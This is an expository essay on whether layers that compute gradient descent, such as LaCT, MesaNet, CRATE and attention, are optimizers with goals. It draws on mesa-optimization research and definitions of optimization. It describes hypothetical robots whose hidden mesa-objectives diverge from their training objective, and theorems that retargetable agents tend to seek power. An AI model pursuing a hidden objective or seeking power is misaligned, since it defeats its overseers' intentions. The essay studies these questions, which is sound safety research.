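
A LaCT layer performs gradient descent on a loss, and it also computes a form of linear attention. Optimizing the loss harder did not help, and reversing the optimization did not hurt. Someone who takes the loss to be the layer's purpose would expect the opposite. Someone who thinks of the layer as attention would expect both results, because extra steps would cause a mismatch and training would compensate for a reversed sign.

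Ascent with values v is the same as descent with values −v, so a defender of the objective can correctly reply that the retrained layer is still an optimizer, with different targets. But if the description fits either direction, we can't use the fact that a layer minimizes this loss to predict what reversing the direction would do. The extra steps did lower the loss, but the assumption that a lower loss benefits the rest of the network was wrong.

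In some designs, lowering the inner loss does help the rest of the network. *GradMem* (2026) describes a model that uses gradient descent to write a passage into a set of memory tokens, then answers questions from that memory without the passage. Taking more steps than usual lowered the inner loss, which measures how well the memory can reconstruct the passage, and also increased the number of exactly correct answers. An inner objective seems to explain a network's behavior only to the extent that the rest of the network depends on that objective being met.

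The LaCT result is a problem for the third premise of the argument from equivalence to goals. The layer optimizes its loss as literally as the line-fitting program does, but the network's performance doesn't depend on whether that loss goes down or up.

Liu and colleagues limit their claim to layers that bind keys to values and whose small model ends in a linear layer with no bias term. They tested only LaCT and ViTTT, though they expect the same of similar designs such as Titans. The claim doesn't cover variants that train end to end, where the inner loop takes gradient steps on the final task loss, such as the error in predicting the next word. The inner objective in those variants is the task itself, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it could be reversed without hurting performance.

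"Linear attention" can also be a misleading label, because φ may be far from linear. In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the softmax attention in a pretrained image model and froze all the inherited weights. With 0.3 million new weights to train, linear attention reached 24.39% accuracy and a test-time training layer with a two-layer inner model reached 65.98%, compared with 72.05% for the original model. Li and colleagues credit the inner model's nonlinearity, which is a property of its structure, not of how well it minimizes anything.

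### Solving the inner problem exactly

LaCT's loss can't be minimized, only pushed further down. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a language model around a loss that can. At every token, their layer finds the linear map with the smallest total squared error over all the keys and values so far, with older ones gradually fading and a small penalty on large weights. Leaving out the fading, the output is

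G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

where G is the sum of each value times its key, H is the sum of each key times itself, and Λ sets the penalty.

The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the earlier example show the difference. For these points, G = 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 and H = 1 + 4 = 5. Without the penalty, the slope is 10/5 = 2, which is correct. A layer that takes one gradient step only multiplies G by a fixed number, which is why it overshot to 8 when all the numbers were four times larger. The exact solution for those larger numbers is still 2, from 160/80. The MesaNet layer can therefore handle the change in scale that made both the trained attention layer and the line-fitting program fail, without anyone shortening its step.

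To avoid inverting a matrix, the layer uses conjugate gradient, an iterative method that can stop once the remaining error is small enough. Some inputs need more iterations than others. With no iterations, the layer reduces to a standard kind of linear attention.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights. At every size, MesaNet had lower perplexity than transformers and than other models with a fixed-size memory, including DeltaNet, which takes one squared-error step per token. It also did better than the other fixed-memory models on tasks that require using distant parts of the text. But it was worse than transformers at recalling specific items from the input, and it needs extra computation roughly in proportion to the number of iterations.

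This layer can also be described as linear attention with an adjusted query, (H + Λ)⁻¹q in place of q. But the objective is much more informative here than in LaCT. It implies that the layer will cope with rescaled inputs, that it can store a new pair in a single step where DeltaNet may need several repetitions, and that more iterations will bring it closer to a definite answer. The objective also couldn't be reversed to maximize squared error, because squared error has no maximum.

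It is less certain that exact minimization lowered the perplexity. MesaNet also has a second matrix, H, that the simpler layers lack, so the improvement could come from having that extra information rather than from using it to minimize a loss. The outer training also still produces the keys and values, so the layer minimizes the mismatch between two sets of numbers that have no meaning outside the network.

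Inner objectives have at least helped researchers invent layers. Lee and colleagues assumed that several linear rules generate the values, and derived a layer that weights each rule by how well it predicts the current value. On several tests, this layer came closer to softmax attention than earlier fixed-memory layers did. But LaCT shows that an objective can be useful for designing a layer without being a good explanation of how the trained layer works.

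### Everything as nested optimization

*Nested Learning* (2025) extends this way of thinking to all of deep learning. It represents a model and its training as a system of nested and parallel optimization problems, in which each component has its own "gradient flow" on its own data. Training the weights is one level, and updating a recurrent layer's fast weights is another. Even ordinary transformers fit, because their in-context learning counts as the solution to a regression problem over the tokens.

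The claim about transformers is easy to verify for a single softmax layer. In the earlier softmax example, weights of 0.05 and 0.95 averaged the values −2 and −4 to −3.9, which is also the number o that minimizes

0.05(−2 − o)² + 0.95(−4 − o)²

A weighted average always minimizes a weighted squared error in this way, so the statement is true of every softmax layer, including one with random weights, and fails the check that rules out empty equivalence claims. The proposal may still be a useful way to organize designs, since engineers can use it to consider what each part should fit and to which data. But if we used it to attribute goals, we would assign a network at least one objective for every component, with no indication of which of them, if any, the network's behavior serves.

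### White-box transformers

Another group of researchers starts from an objective for the whole network and derives the layers from it. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, call their architecture CRATE. Its objective, to be maximized, is

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Here Z holds the current numbers for all the tokens. R estimates how many bits it would take to store them to a given precision, and Rᶜ estimates the same after projecting them onto a set of learned subspaces. The last term counts the nonzero entries. A high score means that the tokens are varied overall, compact within each subspace, and sparse. Each CRATE layer has an attention step derived as gradient descent on Rᶜ, followed by a step derived to make the result sparser. Ordinary training on a task such as classifying images sets the subspaces. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse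 Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023) describes this as separating forward "optimization" from backward "learning".

The networks work reasonably well. CRATE reached 70.8% accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer, with about 22 million weights in each. Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ and sparsity at each layer on 1,000 images. In trained models, both improved with depth "in most cases" and improved more than in untrained models.

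Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the attention step does the opposite of what its derivation promises. Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms of numbers s that are at least 1, so lowering it means lowering s. The derivation relies on the approximation

log s ≈ (s − 1) − (s − 1)²/2

At s = 1.5, the slope of the right-hand side is 0.5, so descent lowers s. But the finished layer keeps only the squared term, which has slope −0.5 at that point, so descent on that term raises s. In a test with twelve attention steps on random tokens, Rᶜ rose at every step.

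The researchers then trained several versions on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. The attention step as derived gave 76.87% accuracy. Reversing its sign, so that it actually lowers Rᶜ, gave 81.52%. Unlike in LaCT, the direction made a difference even after retraining, perhaps because this step uses the same matrix to read from the tokens and write back to them. Flipping that matrix's sign leaves the step unchanged, so training can't compensate for the reversal. The version that Yu and colleagues use did best, at 86.67%, but it has a separate learned output matrix, which the derivation doesn't justify.

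Measurements of the complete objective showed that, before training, the network improved it over roughly the first nine of twelve layers and then made it worse. Training made it worse at almost every layer, even as the networks learned to classify. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that training helped, but they used different images and measured two of the terms separately, leaving out R. In both sets of measurements, each layer has its own learned subspaces, so Rᶜ is a slightly different function at each layer and a falling score isn't quite descent on a single objective.

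The objective is related to performance, even though the networks' layers don't reliably optimize it. Among 64 trained variants, those that scored better on the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and test error, and adding it to the training loss raised accuracy slightly.

ReduNet, an earlier architecture from the same line of research, followed its objective more strictly by calculating each layer's matrices directly from it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says that such layers might need thousands of iterations to optimize the objective well, and that the remedy is to let training adjust the matrices. But training adjusts them to improve the final answers, and nothing then ensures that the layers still optimize the objective they were derived from.

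*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) gives much the same reason why transformers derived from optimization algorithms don't descend steadily once trained. Its solution is to make descent a condition of training. Each layer's output, read out as if it were the final answer, must have a lower average loss on the task than the previous layer's by a set factor.

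They applied this to RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, trained to judge film reviews. With normal training, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19, while with the constraint it fell smoothly. Accuracy on inputs like those in training was about the same either way, so steady descent wasn't necessary for good answers. When the researchers added more noise to the inputs than they had used in training, the constrained model lost less accuracy. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an AI judge preferred the constrained model's answers 50% of the time on clean inputs and about 70% of the time on very noisy ones. The benefit was smaller on another language task, and in one of nine video experiments the constraint made results under noise slightly worse.

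## What makes a system an optimizer

Engineers built gradient steps into the layers of LaCT and CRATE, but whether those layers are optimizers depends on the definition of "optimizer". The second premise of the argument from equivalence to goals relies on a broad definition, under which any system whose computation matches an optimizer's steps is an optimizer.

### Search guided by an explicit objective

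Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A route planner that generates candidate routes, calculates the length of each and keeps the shortest meets this definition. They also count training algorithms, which search through possible weights, and TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a tree search over predicted future states.

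On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap, for example, is not an optimizer, however well it keeps water in, because it runs no algorithm. Filan credits this example largely to another researcher, Abram Demski.

One can also exclude the cap without looking inside it. *The ground of optimization*, an essay that responds to Filan, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which keeps growing after it loses a branch. A capped bottle doesn't, because the water inside was there from the start and a drop placed outside won't go back in. But this depends on the choice of target states. If the target is "water settled at the bottom", a shaken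 bottle qualifies just as the ball does.

The essay also rejects the question of which part of a system does the optimizing. On this view, asking whether a liver is an optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Anyone who accepts this can't use the second premise unchanged, because equivalence claims are usually about one layer of a larger network.

Definitions based on results can also miss real optimizers. Filan argues this in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, which borrows from thought experiments about people who are responsible for an act even though they couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose one robot is carrying a vase to a shelf while another waits to take over if the first breaks down. The first robot is finding its way to the shelf, even though removing it wouldn't change where the vase ends up.

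Some people suspect that we call a system an optimizer only because we don't understand it. A commenter on Filan's essay compared bacteria to the bubbles in boiling water, which also move along a gradient, grow, split and merge. The commenter argued that our understanding of bubbles is why nobody thinks of them as agents. The reply was that a standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain options seems to be an optimization algorithm even to someone who understands every detail of it.

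The definition based on internal search may also be hard to apply to a given network. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and Filan, in a later review of the bottle cap essay, still knew of none that would settle whether a system is an optimizer from its mechanism alone.

### Three objectives for one network

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives for a trained network that optimizes. The training algorithm uses the base objective to choose between networks, and the network uses its mesa-objective to choose between options. The behavioral objective is the one the network's behavior appears to optimize. They define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioral objective, which may be no more informative than "behave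 like this brick", but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective.

One of their examples is a robot that is rewarded in training for cleaning floors, but whose own objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. As long as the floor is the easiest place to find dust, an observer would conclude that the robot's objective is a clean floor. The difference appears when the robot finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. A false belief can also hide a mesa-objective. Another of their robots has the objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans well only because it wrongly believes that vacuumed dirt is destroyed. If it corrected that belief, it would stop cleaning, although its objective would be the same.

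Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer in unfamiliar conditions to pursue its mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because it computes its behavior from the mesa-objective. The trained attention layer doesn't fit this expectation well. On inputs much larger than those in training, its fixed step overshot and increased the squared error. If squared error is the layer's mesa-objective, someone who saw only its behavior on those inputs might conclude that it was maximizing the error.

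### The dispute over the attention result

In their first paper on attention, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". In their later work on sequences, they explain that they use the term to emphasize that the mechanism was produced by training and is not inherent in the model. This explains the "mesa" part of the word but leaves open whether the mechanism is an optimizer in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues meant.

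Users of the forum LessWrong argued about this in 2022, and *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post that summarizes the attention result, quotes two of them. One, davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The other, nostalgebraist, thought it vacuous to call such a network an optimizer, because any program optimizes some function if we may choose the function to suit the program. Nostalgebraist argued that the word should require an ability to adapt to a change of objective. Nostalgebraist accepted that these networks carry out gradient descent on squared error, but only as a single fixed operation, not by applying a general gradient descent procedure to that objective.

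Two programs illustrate the distinction. The first takes any function, computes its derivative and uses it to step toward lower values. The second multiplies each prediction error by an input and adds up the products. The total is the derivative of the squared error, but the program never takes a derivative and cannot accept a different function. The attention layer is like the second program.

A single application of the layer doesn't even distinguish squared error from other losses. In the worked example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the gradient at a slope of 0 is −5 for both squared error and the dot-product loss, which here is −w times the average of xᵢyᵢ. With a step size of 0.1, the first step therefore raises the slope by 0.5 on either loss. The second step adds 0.375 on squared error, because the errors have shrunk, but another 0.5 on the dot-product loss. The constructed layer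 also adds 0.375 when applied again, because its first application reduced the targets of the known points. The case for squared error in particular therefore depends on how the layer behaves when applied repeatedly.

Nostalgebraist's requirement may exclude too much, however. *The ground of optimization* includes a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of

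4x(x² − 2)

This is the derivative of the objective (x² − 2)², and a person worked it out in advance. The program also calculates the objective on every pass, but no other line uses the result, so deleting that calculation would change nothing. The program never takes a derivative either, yet most people would call it an optimizer. A defender of the second premise could say the same of the attention layer. The unused line also shows why finding a number inside a network that tracks some score isn't enough to identify an objective, since the rest of the computation may not depend on that number.

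Others in the discussion cared more about what the network's objective is than about how the network represents it. Squared error depends only on how well an internal model fits the numbers in the input, while arguments that optimizers will seek power usually assume an objective that depends on the output's effects in the world. The reply was that this is no reason not to call the network an optimizer, because if only systems that seek power counted, gradient descent, which produces these networks, wouldn't be an optimizer either.

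### Changing the objective

Nostalgebraist was asking for retargetability. *The ground of optimization* defines this as being able to make a microscopic change to a system so that it still optimizes, but for a different target. Altering a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll anywhere but the bottom of its valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

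The retargetability test excludes the empty objective (y − f(x))² because it contains the whole network f, so nobody can change the objective without also changing the machinery.

Programs that engineers write as search procedures can easily pass this test. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes one that searches for rules for deciding which data a processor should keep in its fast memory. Engineers can redirect it by replacing only the code that calculates the reward, for example to favor instructions completed per cycle over the share of requests that the fast memory can serve. The search loop stays the same, but the rules it finds have a different structure.

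The results are more mixed for four other systems.

| System | Small change that redirects it | Change that would take more |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Reverse the scores of positions | An aim that its learned move suggestions don't serve |
| Square-root program | Replace 2 with 3 in the formula | An objective whose derivative has a different form |
| Linear attention layer | Reverse the sign of the projection matrix | Absolute error in place of squared error |
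| Image classifier | Swap two rows of the last layer | A category that its features don't distinguish |

A traditional chess engine generates legal moves, looks ahead and scores the positions it reaches. If someone reverses the scores, the same search plays as if losing were the aim. But many strong engines save time by using a neural network trained to suggest moves that help it win. Reversing only the scores would leave such an engine choosing mostly among moves that a player trying to win would consider. How retargetable an engine is therefore depends on how much its moves depend on search and how much on learned suggestions.

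The same problem affects a safety proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which is to find the general-purpose search inside an AI system, find the system's internal representation of something like its user's intentions, and make that the target of the search. If this worked, it wouldn't matter which mesa-objective training had produced. The essay acknowledges that trained systems may not contain a retargetable search, and that the method doesn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Even if there is a search, redirecting it may achieve little if the parts that generate plans still produce ones suited to the old objective.

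Changing one number makes the square-root program find the square root of 3. *The ground of optimization* also points out that the program will still converge on the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. This is true only for some values. Overwriting the estimate with 0 stops the program immediately, a negative value can send it to minus the square root of 2, and 100 makes the estimates grow without end.

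Solvers that use no search are harder to classify. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), the line through the origin that minimizes the squared error has slope Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 8/5 = 1.6. A program that calculates this fraction gets the same answer as the line-fitting program without trying any other slope, so it isn't an optimizer if optimizing requires search. The program is also no more retargetable than the attention layer.

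Changing the examples in the input makes the attention layer fit a different line, but the objective is still the squared error on those examples. Reversing the sign of the projection matrix turns gradient descent into gradient ascent, so the layer is retargetable in that one respect. However, no choice of weights will make it take gradient steps on absolute error.

The image classifier resembles an optimizer more than it should, in two ways. Swapping the right two rows of its last layer is a small change that makes it label cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and leaves everything else the same. A typical classifier also calculates a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. Taken literally, this fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs for one that scores high, although they think classifiers generally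 don't optimize. To exclude classifiers, the definition would need to specify how much computation the search must involve. Picking the largest of a thousand scores takes almost no computation compared with calculating them.

### How much may change

If changes of any size are allowed, every network is retargetable, because someone could replace all its weights with another network's. At the other extreme, a new prompt might be enough to give a network a new objective. Between these extremes, giving it a new objective might mean changing one internal number that selects the objective, or changing half of a circuit. In the last case, it may be more accurate to say that someone has built a new circuit than redirected the old one.

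There may be no sharp boundary between optimizers and other systems, but a relative standard would make the choice of where to draw one less arbitrary. One could compare the effort needed to redirect the system with the effort needed to build an equally good optimizer from scratch. Researchers have similarly defined a network as capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to perform well much faster than training from scratch would.

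Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved that a transformer with L + 1 layers can approximate L steps of gradient descent on any of a broad class of smooth, bowl-shaped losses. They also constructed a transformer that changes its objective according to its input. It computes summary statistics of the examples, then fits a line if the targets are quantities or separates classes if they are categories. Another construction fits several candidate models to some of the examples, measures each candidate's error on the remaining examples and selects a good one. This procedure is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than a gradient step is, because it compares options using a score that it calculates.

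In their experiments, one trained transformer came close to the best possible error on regression tasks with two different levels of noise. Each level calls for a different penalty on large weights, and transformers trained on only one level did worse on the other. These results show that a trained network can adapt its method to its input, but not that it does so by comparing candidates. The network also adapts only among methods that training has prepared it for, which is a weaker ability than accepting a new objective.

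A transformer built by hand can be given a new objective without any change to its weights. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose weights for a 13-layer transformer that takes its own output as its next input, so that it carries out a program written in the input. One such program trains a small neural network by gradient descent, and rewriting the program changes the objective. But the program could also be a calculator. A laptop is equally flexible, and nobody would call it an optimizer until it runs an optimization program. So the test should require that small changes turn one kind of optimization into another, not just that they change the behavior. The researchers also caution that they chose the weights in a way that is nothing like how developers train real language models.

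### A formal version

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical definition of retargetability. One of their examples is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost kills the player immediately, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set that contains only death and B the set that contains the other two endings. A decision procedure f takes some setting θ, such as a list of utilities, and gives the probability of ending in A or B. It is retargetable from A to B if there is one rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

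if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

Suppose the utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. An agent that maximizes utility dies. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each setting of the utilities that leads to death therefore has two variants that lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in such cases at least twice as many settings favor survival as favor death. They regard staying alive as a simple form of seeking power because it keeps more options open.

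The definition suits that theorem, but it is too broad to identify optimizers. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives with probability 2/3 whatever the utilities are. No setting makes death more likely than survival, so the condition holds trivially. An agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1 also qualifies, though one that always chooses death does not. The definition tests whether rearranging a setting can shift the outcome, and an agent can meet it without searching or even responding to utilities.

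Turner and Tadepalli also apply retargetability to the training process, not to the agent it produces. Training is usually easy to redirect, since different rewards or labels produce different networks. An image classifier's developers could train it to detect tumors instead of cats, but that doesn't make the finished classifier an optimizer. According to *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a forum post about the paper, the results are informative about decision-makers that "care about things", for example by choosing according to how many diamonds each decision leads to. To apply the results to a trained network, someone would first have to show that it makes decisions that way.

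### Why training might produce internal search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect that training will sometimes produce networks that search. One is that search copes well with variety. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. Suppose training can supply P bits in total. It can use f(x) of them to produce a network that performs x bits of search on each task, and the rest to tune the network's responses directly. If there are N kinds of task and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to be divided among them, but the network can apply all its search to the current task. The total for each task is

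(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P be 100 bits and let each bit of internal search use 10 of them. Putting everything into search then provides 10 bits per task, however many kinds of task there are. Tuning alone provides 20 bits per task with 5 kinds of task, 10 with 10 kinds, and 5 with 20 kinds, so search provides more once there are more than 10 kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that the tasks have nothing in common. If one learned habit helps with many kinds of task, tuning doesn't have to be divided N ways, and habits stay competitive up to a larger N.

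The other reason is that search can be a short way to encode complicated behavior. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. If training favors simple networks, it might produce the general program even from a single maze. The paper also suggests that learning to predict people may encourage search, because people often optimize, and a network that can model optimization may be able to reuse the same machinery for its own search.

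They also describe several reasons a network might not learn to search. A few simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, so search would add nothing. Search also takes time when the network runs, so a penalty on running time favors rules of thumb worked out during training. And gradient descent changes a network in small steps, each of which has to help or at least do little harm. If search is useful only once most of its parts are in place, training may never produce it, however well the finished version would perform. Engineers can also reduce the pressure on a network to learn search by building search into the system themselves, as they did for chess and Go.

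In the attention experiments, trained layers matched gradient descent only if their training tasks were varied enough, which is consistent with the argument from variety. Training also reached this solution easily, but that is weak evidence about how easily training produces a planner. One gradient step is useful by itself, and each further layer can improve on the last, so training can reach the solution gradually. A planner, however, needs ways to generate plans, predict their effects and score them, and none of these is much use without the others. Still, researchers have found signs of planning in some game-playing networks.

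### What the equivalence results add

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that producing it in an existing system would probably take an artificial setup designed for the purpose. The regression experiments were close to such a setup, since every input was a set of examples to fit. In them, training produced weights that carry out a known optimization algorithm. This refutes the view that neural networks can't learn such an algorithm, or that training would never favor one, and to that extent davidad was right.

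The equivalence doesn't establish the second premise as Hubinger and colleagues would understand it. The layer moves from one slope to another without comparing them, so it doesn't detect an overshoot, and few small changes would give it a different objective. The premise is true of the layer if optimizing only requires carrying out the steps of gradient descent. But under that definition, knowing that a system is an optimizer gives us little basis for predicting what it will do in new conditions.

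The results also don't show what a more capable network would optimize. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the range of mesa-objectives that transformers can support as a key unknown. It describes the evidence for simple supervised tasks as overwhelming, but finds very little research on more complex ones, and calls for better ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from other kinds of in-context learning. In the regression experiments, the researchers chose tasks that reward fitting a line and used linear attention, which can do little else. An optimizer that emerged from richer training could have a very different kind of objective.

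## When an objective is a goal

People on both sides of the LessWrong dispute over the attention networks accepted that squared error measures only fit to data, not effects in the world. They could therefore call the networks optimizers and still deny that the networks have the kind of goals that worry safety researchers.

The third premise of the argument from equivalence to goals rules out that position, because it implies that a system that optimizes L has L as its goal. A better premise would specify what else has to be true of L for it to be the system's goal.

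### Changing the number or changing the room

You can't tell from an objective's formula alone whether it is a goal. Suppose a device stores the number 20 and its sensor measures the room at 17 degrees. The squared difference is 9. A forecasting device can reduce this to zero by changing its number to 17, while a heater's controller can do so by warming the room to 20 degrees. Both minimize the same function, but only the controller is a candidate for having a warm room as its goal.

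*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the same contrast in active inference, a theory that extends free energy minimization from perception to action. Perception changes beliefs to fit the world, while action changes the world to fit preferred observations. On this theory, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". The attention networks are like the forecaster, because they change only numbers inside the network and leave the examples in the prompt as they were.

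An equivalence proof shows how a layer reduces a quantity inside the network. Any effect outside the network depends on what people or machines do with the output, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Five conditions and eight systems

Proposals for what turns an objective into a goal draw on five conditions:

1. The objective scores outcomes outside the computation.
2. The system represents how its outputs affect those outcomes, and this representation influences what it does.
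3. If something disturbs the system, it still tends to reach the outcome, by different means if necessary.
4. The system keeps the same objective from one situation to the next.
5. Missing the outcome is a failure by the system's own standard, not just by the standard of a designer, user or observer.

The table applies these conditions to seven familiar systems and to a stack of the hand-built attention layers. A ball and a plant don't contain an objective, so their entries refer to the outcomes they tend toward, which are the bottom of the valley and full growth.

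| System | Outside outcomes | Represents effects | Varied means | Same objective | Own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Square-root program | No | No | Narrowly | Yes | No |
| Ball in a valley | Yes | No | Narrowly | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Narrowly | Until someone resets it | No |
| Route planner | Through its map | Partly | Only if run again | For one request | No |
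| Chess engine | Within a game | Yes | Within a game | Yes | Disputed |
| Plant | Yes | No | Broadly | Yes | Disputed |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Broadly | Mostly | Yes |

The conditions give the most conflicting results for the plant and the chess engine. A plant reaches an outcome in the world despite many kinds of damage, without representing what its growth will lead to. A chess engine represents the effects of every move it considers, but its objective covers only the game.

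Some of the other entries depend on details. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets cold, so the outcome the thermostat controls may be the sensor's temperature rather than the room's. A route planner represents what would happen if someone drove along each route, but not what would happen if it displayed that route. If it sends thousands of drivers down the same street, the resulting traffic jam doesn't affect how it scores the routes.

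*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the second condition the essential one. It defines agency as the ability to model counterfactual outcomes of one's own actions, which excludes thermostats and plants. A weaker requirement is that the system represents the outcome itself. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states. It says that a mental state is the cause of an action if the agent wouldn't perform the action without that state and, with it, would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

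A thermostat's setting affects what the thermostat does, unlike the unused objective in the square-root program. In a room at 17 degrees, turning the setting from 20 down to 15 switches off the heater. The thermostat therefore has something like a desire, and its temperature reading is something like a belief. But List also asks whether we need to treat the system as an agent to explain what it does. We don't need to for a thermostat, because a wiring diagram explains it well enough.

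Testing whether a system keeps the same objective is harder than it seems, because the answer depends on how we describe the objective. A route planner's objective changes with each new destination if we describe it as "the shortest route to the station", but stays the same if we describe it as "the shortest route to whatever destination the user entered". The squared error of an attention layer changes with the examples in the same way. People also change their goals. When someone gives up one career for another, we don't conclude that they never had goals. Levine treats the ability to choose and revise goals, and to pursue them for months or years, as a sign of greater agency. So this condition should allow an objective to change, but not so often that knowing it doesn't help us predict what the system will do next.

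### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, get its score and try another, and only its final choice matters. One example is an algorithm that tests many combinations of network weights and outputs the best one. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. Each turn the missile makes affects which turns it can make later.

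Success also has to be measured differently for a selection process and a missile. An observer can judge a selection process by comparing its choice with a random option from the same set. A missile has no such set of options, so the observer has to decide what else could have happened and which outcomes count as good. The missile may not contain any score that would settle this.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers only selection. Demski points out that the definition excludes plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated environments, and probably guided missiles. A missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target but steer by fixed formulas, without comparing alternatives. A chess program combines selection and control. It selects each move by searching, and it is a controller during a match because it can't take back a move. It might search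 perfectly and still lose because it scores positions badly.

This distinction exposes a gap between the second and third premises, because the second, read strictly, is about selection, while people usually attribute goals to systems that control something. A route planner selects a route without controlling the car, whereas a missile only controls its flight. The attention layer fits neither description well. Demski compares a local step like the layer's gradient step to a controller working inside a search, but the layer controls only a set of numbers in the network.

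The main objection comes from Demski, who proposes several ways to distinguish selection from control and finds counterexamples to them. One proposal is that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample because it is clearly selection but never reaches a final result. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system instead of two kinds of system. The distinction would still be useful here, because analyzing a system as a controller requires knowing how its outputs affect its surroundings, and a proof about a layer's arithmetic doesn't show that.

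### Recovering from disturbance

The third condition resembles the definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization*, which requires a system to keep tending toward its target states despite disturbances. Moving billiard balls fail this test, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

Systems can pass the test to very different degrees. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier across the valley stops it. If a capable robot in the same valley has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. But a tiny change to the robot's code could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. The essay counts both the ball alone and the ball with the robot as optimizing systems, but only the robot as a goal-directed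 agent.

A network can match gradient descent at every step and still fail to recover from a disturbance as gradient descent does. For example, a stack of the constructed attention layers can use the known points (1, 2) and (2, 4) to predict y at x = 3. The first layer predicts 1.5, the second adds 1.125, and further layers bring the prediction closer to 6. If someone overwrites the 1.5 with 10, the second layer still adds 1.125, because it calculates its step from the remaining errors on the known points, not from the current prediction. The prediction ends up near 14.5, and no later layer corrects it. The square-root program can recover from a change like this because it calculates each step from its current estimate.

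The definition may be too broad for identifying goals. A reviewer whose comments were published with the essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent, the reviewer says, can steer many possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If the definition doesn't require this ability, bacteria that spread an infection and a climate that warms itself would count as the same kind of risk as AI, although they need very different solutions.

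Levine makes a similar point with a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it cools the room further whenever the temperature drops. The thermostat reaches its target only while the equipment around it works as its designers assumed. To keep succeeding after such changes, an agent would need to track what each piece of equipment does.

A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine presents, makes this precise for a simple class of decisions. An experimenter changes parts of the agent's environment one at a time and tells the agent about each change. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. If its regret never exceeds δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its score, and the model's error shrinks to zero as δ does.

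For example, suppose one treatment works only on patients with a certain hidden condition, another works only on patients without it, and the agent's score is the number of cures. The experimenter gradually raises the share α of patients with the condition. If the cure rates are a and b, the agent should switch treatments when

αa = (1 − α)b

An agent that switches at α = 1/3 acts as if a is twice b. Repeating this procedure for other variables recovers the rest of the model.

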